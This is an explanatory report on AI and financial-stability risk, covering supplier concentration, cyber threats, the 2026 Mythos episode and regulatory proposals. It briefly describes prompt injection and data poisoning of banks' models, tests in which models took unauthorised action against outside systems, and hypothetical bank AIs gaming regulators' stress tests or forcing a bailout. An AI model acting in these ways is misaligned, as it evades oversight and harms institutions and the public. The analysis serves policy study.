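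The FSB thinks open-weight models could also reduce dependence on particular suppliers. Their developers publish the model's internal parameters, so a bank can download a copy and run it on its own computers, even after a failure at the developer. The FSB points to DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that strong models need not be so expensive. But it reported that proprietary models generally performed better and had more users. In July 2025, only 6 of the top 25 language models on a public leaderboard had open-source licences.

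If forty banks download and run their own copies of one open model, no single outage will stop them all, but they will share its blind spots and any security flaw in it, and they will still need chips.

### How AI changes cyber attacks

Gambacorta argues that generative AI helps criminals write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, and produce malicious software. It can also imitate a person's voice or face. Rodríguez Fernández lists a deepfake fraud in January 2024 that cost the engineering company Arup HK$200 million.

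A bank's own AI systems are new targets for attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a customer's letter, and the model may follow them. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. A fraud detector trained on corrupted examples might learn to treat certain criminal payments as normal, yet its overall accuracy could still look fine.

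Such attacks do more damage when many banks share a supplier, because a poisoned model there would affect every client rather than a single bank. *Cyber risk in central banking*, a 2022 paper that Gambacorta co-wrote, had already found that central banks' security experts expected large losses from a major attack, especially one on a big technology company that provides critical cloud services.

AI also helps defenders. *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), which Gambacorta co-wrote, reports a January 2024 survey of 32 members of a network of central banks' security chiefs. Three quarters agreed, fully or partly, that AI could bring their organisation more benefits than risks, and 6% disagreed. Compared with traditional methods of dealing with cyber threats, 44% rated AI effective or very effective, and another 41%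 moderately effective. Respondents expected the greatest benefits from automating routine tasks and responding faster.

Almost all respondents (96%) rated the risk of using AI in cyber security at 5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Their main concerns were social engineering (deceiving staff) and the unauthorised disclosure of data.

The survey is small and records only opinions. The paper reports that 71% of respondents were already using generative AI, but the question was about "AI systems", which could include much older tools. More importantly, the experts were judging benefits to their own institutions. A central bank can gain from better threat detection even if AI makes the financial system more fragile, so the survey does not contradict Gambacorta's argument about systemic risk. SEACEN's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) reports a later survey, from November 2025,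 in which 95% of respondents named information security as a pressing concern in governing AI and 84% named risks from outside suppliers.

### Mythos and the events of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. The company gave it only to selected partners, about 40 organisations by Rodríguez Fernández's count, including JPMorganChase. On 18 May, Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB on weaknesses the model had identified in the global financial system. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, had asked for the briefing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*, the audience would be G20 finance ministries and central banks.

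These reports came before the briefing and did not describe the weaknesses. Tests give a better idea of what the model can do. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July bulletin by BIS economists other than Gambacorta, cites results from Britain's AI Security Institute. Mythos passed 68.6% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% a few weeks later. Each also took over an entire simulated company network in some attempts. The bulletin estimates that the computing for one attempt at a full attack would cost $5,000–10,000 with Mythos and could cost $50–100 with cheaper models, though a cheaper model may need many more attempts.

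Defenders used the new models too. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement. The number of critical software flaws reported worldwide went from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, although part of any such rise reflects a growing software industry and more people looking for flaws. Even so, according to the bulletin, the costs may favour attackers, who need only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system all the time. In *When machines attack*, a September paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, Yong (2026) called frontier models a "game changer" for cyber threats and also saw significant uses for them in defence.

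The tests support Gambacorta's claim that AI would make attacks cheaper and more sophisticated. His 2025 article focused on deception and on manipulating models. It included little about AI finding flaws in ordinary software, though the 2024 survey paper had listed that danger.

The Firefox case gives less support to his claim about concentrated AI suppliers, because Firefox is not an AI product and the weakness that banks share in such cases is common software. Rodríguez Fernández warns that one type of exploit could affect dozens or hundreds of institutions at once because financial firms rely on the same few operating systems, browsers and payment networks. Shared code also creates an externality, a cost that one firm's choice imposes on others. A bank that looks for flaws pays for the whole search but gets only part of the benefit, so it may search too little and leave other users exposed.

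Mythos showed that access to the best defensive tools can also be concentrated, which Gambacorta had not emphasised. JPMorganChase could use the model to check its own systems, while most banks could not. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks, so one company's lead may be brief, but attackers may also soon have access to similarly capable models.

On 31 August, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* about the risks from frontier AI. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey told financial firms and technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once, or in technology they share. Martin adds that the letter followed security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute in which advanced models took unauthorised action against outside systems. Gambacorta's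 cyber argument is mostly about criminals who use AI rather than models that act without permission.

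## What does he want regulators to do, and what have they done?

In the 2024 working paper, Gambacorta, Aldasoro and their colleagues argue that regulators should address an AI risk in finance only if it is an externality that threatens financial stability, market integrity, competition, data privacy or consumers. They would leave other risks, such as poor customer service, to the market.

If a bank's chatbot gives slow and useless answers, customers leave and the bank itself bears the loss. But when its trading model sells heavily in a falling market, the sales also lower the value of bonds that other banks hold. The bank doesn't bear those banks' losses, so it has too little reason to prevent them.

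The test is harder to apply to shared models. The first bank to buy a credit model adds almost nothing to systemic risk, but the fortieth to buy the same model may add a lot. Neither bank can easily find out who else uses it. Regulators would need a record of which firms use which models before they could say where the externality begins.

Aldasoro and colleagues also want regulators to act early, for example by evaluating models for systemic risks. But they think generative AI and agents are too unpredictable for regulators to write effective rules quickly, so they start from general principles.

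### Goals that conflict

In the 2025 report for the Centre for Economic Policy Research and IESE, Foucault and colleagues use a "policy triangle" from earlier research. Its corners are stability and market integrity, efficiency and competition, and privacy and consumer protection. Each side represents a trade-off between two of these goals.

Stability can conflict with competition. New lenders may cut prices and bring better technology, but economists have long debated whether more competition makes banks take more risk. Big technology companies complicate the debate because they may enter the market as challengers and come to dominate it.

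Competition can also conflict with privacy. A lender that sees people's payments can offer credit to those without a credit history, but they give up some privacy in return. The lender may also work out the highest interest rate each borrower would accept. Foucault and colleagues show that a company able to do this could serve more customers than an ordinary monopoly and still leave them worse off, because it keeps the whole benefit of each sale.

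The third trade-off is between privacy and stability. Supervisors need detailed data to detect money laundering or a build-up of risk, and some of that data is personal.

Different authorities are responsible for different goals in the triangle. A competition authority might want a technology company to share customer data with smaller rivals, while a privacy regulator might object. Foucault and colleagues don't rank the goals, so the triangle shows where they conflict but not which should take priority.

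### From principles to a loan chatbot

Aldasoro and colleagues draw eight principles from European, American, Chinese and international frameworks. AI should benefit society, be transparent, treat people fairly, protect privacy, operate safely and perform reliably. Someone should be accountable for it, and people should oversee critical decisions. These principles describe what makes a single system good and barely cover variety across the market.

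To turn the principles into practice, the authors arrange possible measures in a grid. The rows come from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the columns are the stages of an AI system from design to widespread use. The table below rewords the entries slightly.

| | Design, training and evaluation | Deployment and use | Long-term diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
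| Govern (promote good practice) | Developer guidelines, limits on where a system may operate | Checklists before launch, stepwise roll-out | Skills for regulators and industry, understanding of public opinion |
| Map (make systems visible) | Technical documentation, access to information | Forecasts of likely impacts, visibility into AI agents | Coordinated labelling, monitoring of global adoption |
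| Measure (evaluate risks) | Tests of capabilities, outside audits | Incident sharing, adversarial and stress tests, war-gaming | Measurement of economic effects and changes in each sector |
| Manage (set incentives) | Assurance services, registration of high-risk uses | Red lines, clear liability | Redistribution, competition and substitutable suppliers |

An appendix gives the example of a bank's loan application chatbot that answers questions, uses connected tools to check customers' identity and creditworthiness, and emails them personalised loan offers. It can therefore do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions.

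Under the grid, the bank might decide before launch which loans the chatbot may handle and document the data behind it. An outside auditor would check whether the chatbot treats similar applicants alike. The bank would then try it on a few hundred customers, with staff approving every offer.

Once the chatbot is in wider use, testers try to trick it into accepting a false identity, and the bank tells other banks about serious failures. A red line might be that the chatbot can't offer more than a certain sum without human approval. The bank also needs to know who pays if the chatbot promises a rate that doesn't exist. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a case from outside finance in which Air Canada was liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer.

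In the long run, authorities would monitor systemic risk by tracking how many lenders use such chatbots and whether the lenders could replace the supplier. Suppose twenty banks' chatbots run on one model, and an update makes all of them stricter towards restaurants. Each bank might pass its own audit while restaurants everywhere struggle to borrow.

### Few details on protecting the whole system

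Most of the grid covers individual firms and products, with measures such as documentation, audits, checklists and liability rules that can make one bank's chatbot safer. The paper barely specifies the macroprudential measures, which are stress tests, war-gaming, substitutable suppliers and circuit breakers (automatic pauses in trading).

"Adversarial and stress testing" could mean only putting one model under pressure. A macroprudential version would apply the same shock to many banks' systems and add up the resulting sales. War-gaming, in which officials and firms rehearse a crisis, comes with no scenario or list of participants. Circuit breakers appear only in the appendix on the 2008 crisis, as a possible way to stop agents from spreading trouble. The grid lists substitutability as a goal but gives no target for how quickly a bank should be able to change supplier.

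The paper also proposes no way to measure how similar banks' models are, although much of Gambacorta's argument depends on it. The authors acknowledge that much of the grid still needs testing. In his later Spanish article, Gambacorta does not propose a measure of similarity either. He recommends transparency, accountability, fairness, safety and human oversight, plus harmonised rules and closer cooperation between regulators.

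In 2018, Chinese authorities told financial institutions to file their algorithms, disclose the risks and intervene manually to limit procyclicality, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. This policy comes closer to what Gambacorta's argument requires, because a regulator that compared the filings could look for firms with similar algorithms before a crisis revealed them.

### Remedies for concentration

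For the AI supply chain, Gambacorta and Shreeti propose more data sharing, public datasets for training models, and investment in open-source foundation models. They also want to make it cheaper for customers to switch cloud providers, since they consider cloud computing one of the main bottlenecks. They say authorities should monitor these markets regularly.

These remedies would mainly help competition, which doesn't always make finance more stable. Public datasets and open-source models help small firms compete, but they could also make lenders' models more alike.

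Cheaper switching lets a bank leave a supplier that raises its prices or often breaks down. It helps less during a sudden outage, because the bank must already have its systems ready to run elsewhere, and the remaining cloud providers may not have enough capacity for every customer that moves at once.

Suppliers work across borders, so Gambacorta and his co-authors also want international cooperation. Without it, a firm could move its business to the country with the weakest rules. Foucault and colleagues call for common standards on AI governance and common ways to assess models that change after launch. They point to the G7's Hiroshima Process and to the Paris summit of February 2025, where around 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom, home to two of the world's largest financial centres, did not sign.

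### Could authorities hand the job to AI?

Authorities can also use AI themselves. Aldasoro and colleagues think it could help microprudential supervisors predict which institutions will fail and spot market manipulation. They are more doubtful about its use in macroprudential policy, citing five difficulties identified by Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023). The last column gives the working paper's reasons why better AI may ease each difficulty.

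| Difficulty | What it means | How better AI may help |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Crises are rare, so a model has few to learn from | By learning from detailed transactions, news and simulated crises |
| Unique crises | Each crisis has its own causes, which become clear only afterwards | By finding signs of risk that different kinds of crisis share |
| Lucas critique | People change their behaviour when policy changes, so old patterns stop holding | By reasoning about cause and effect under different policies |
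| Vague objectives | A goal such as "maintaining financial stability" is too broad for a machine to pursue reliably | By working from clearer goals, if alignment methods improve |
| Misalignment | AI may reach its goal in ways that harm society | By acting more consistently with human values, if alignment methods improve |

Danielsson and Uthemann give examples of several of these. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. In 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, which included securities built from risky mortgages, and the market's importance became clear only afterwards. For misalignment, they describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that had not been told to spare its own ships and won a naval wargame by sinking the slowest ones so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre.

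The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that past data can mislead when a new policy changes how people behave. For example, suppose an AI system learns from past data that funds rarely fail after a 10% loss, and a central bank then promises to help any fund that loses more. Funds now have less reason to avoid large losses, so the old data understate the danger.

Aldasoro and colleagues present the improvements in the last column as possibilities and cite no system that has achieved them. The improvements that rely on detailed transactions are more plausible than those that rely on simulated crises, because transactions would add real information about how banks depend on one another, while simulations mostly reflect what their designers already imagined. AI reasons much better now than it did in 2024, but it still has few crises to learn from. Better reasoning also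 can't decide how much taxpayers should spend on a rescue, because that is a political choice.

Danielsson and Uthemann add that model homogeneity can weaken supervision. If a supervisor and a bank use the same supplier's AI, the supervisor may miss the bank's mistakes because its own system makes them too. They advise authorities to use different systems from the firms they regulate and to consult several suppliers on important questions. They also doubt that AI can remain just an adviser, because officials who have seen it give good advice for years may stop questioning it and in effect let it make the decisions.

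### More ambitious proposals

Even so, Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to use far more AI, because they expect banks' own systems to speed up crises. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they argue that events that once took days or weeks could now take minutes or hours. They propose that authorities build their own AI, train it on public and confidential data, and connect it directly to private firms' AI systems.

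A central bank could then run a stress test in rounds. It might tell every bank's AI that bond prices had fallen by 5% and ask what each would do. If most would sell, the central bank would estimate the further fall in prices and ask again. After several rounds, it could see whether the selling would die out or lead to more selling. Unlike the working paper's grid, this would test directly whether banks' systems are likely to act together.

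It would also be expensive. Danielsson and Uthemann say private firms already spend several orders of magnitude more on AI than the authorities do, and that the authorities have not yet committed the money needed for computing, staff and data. They suggest partnerships with private companies as a possible solution.

They also expect banks to manipulate the system. A bank's AI could learn which answers satisfy the regulator and then act differently in a real crisis. A direct link between a central bank and every large bank would also be an attractive target for attackers.

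*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) adds "triggered facilities" to the list. These would provide emergency liquidity automatically once certain conditions were met, which could matter if a bank run unfolded faster than officials could meet and decide what to do. However, banks might take more risk if they knew exactly when help would come, and an AI system might even sell assets to push the market to the trigger. Danielsson and Uthemann's 2023 paper had already raised the possibility that AI would create a run or fire sale to obtain a bailout.

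The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, where Gambacorta had spoken three months earlier, published a more conventional list in December 2025. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, think existing tools will probably be enough if authorities adjust them. Their main proposals are to:

- recalibrate banks' capital (which absorbs losses) and liquidity (which covers sudden withdrawals), with extra requirements for a bank that uses AI imprudently
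- use circuit breakers in more markets and more often
- prepare central banks to lend faster and to a broader range of institutions
- label financial products that rely on AI
- give AI providers "skin in the game", meaning a financial stake in the results, and require firms that use AI to understand its risks
- give supervisors more staff and computing power, partly by pooling resources across the EU.

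The committee goes further than Gambacorta by linking AI to tools supervisors already know how to use. But it doesn't say how much more capital or liquidity banks would need, and higher requirements could make loans more expensive.

Circuit breakers also have drawbacks. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that prices become more volatile as they approach the level that would halt trading, and they warn that business could move abroad. Making AI providers share losses would first require clear laws on who is responsible when AI causes harm. Supervisors have tight budgets and would also have to compete with banks, hedge funds and technology companies for scarce experts.

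### What is in force by late 2026

The EU has gone furthest in overseeing suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 and lets European supervisors oversee technology companies that are critical to finance. In November 2025, the supervisors designated 19 such companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

This helps with Gambacorta's concern about single points of failure but does less about shared errors. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the act is designed for resilience and does not address the systemic risks that suppliers may create.

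The United Kingdom has had similar rules since January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and those suppliers must then test their resilience and report serious incidents to the financial regulators. A supplier has no duties under these rules until the Treasury designates it, no matter how many banks depend on it.

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act uses this term more broadly than people in finance do, to mean large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society.

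The act treats AI used to assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the loan chatbot would probably fall under its strict requirements if it served individuals. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Trading models are not on the high-risk list. Cecchetti and colleagues consider the act useful but think it does too little about most sources of systemic risk, because it focuses on harm to individuals.

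Gambacorta's 2025 description of American policy was out of date when it appeared. His Spanish article and the report by Foucault and colleagues both describe a move from voluntary guidance to executive action, based on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order was still in force when the 2024 working paper described it as current policy.

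Without the order, few of the measures in these accounts were binding. In 2024, Aldasoro and colleagues reported that the United States had no significant legislation on AI. The other steps they listed were voluntary: a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022 and commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023.
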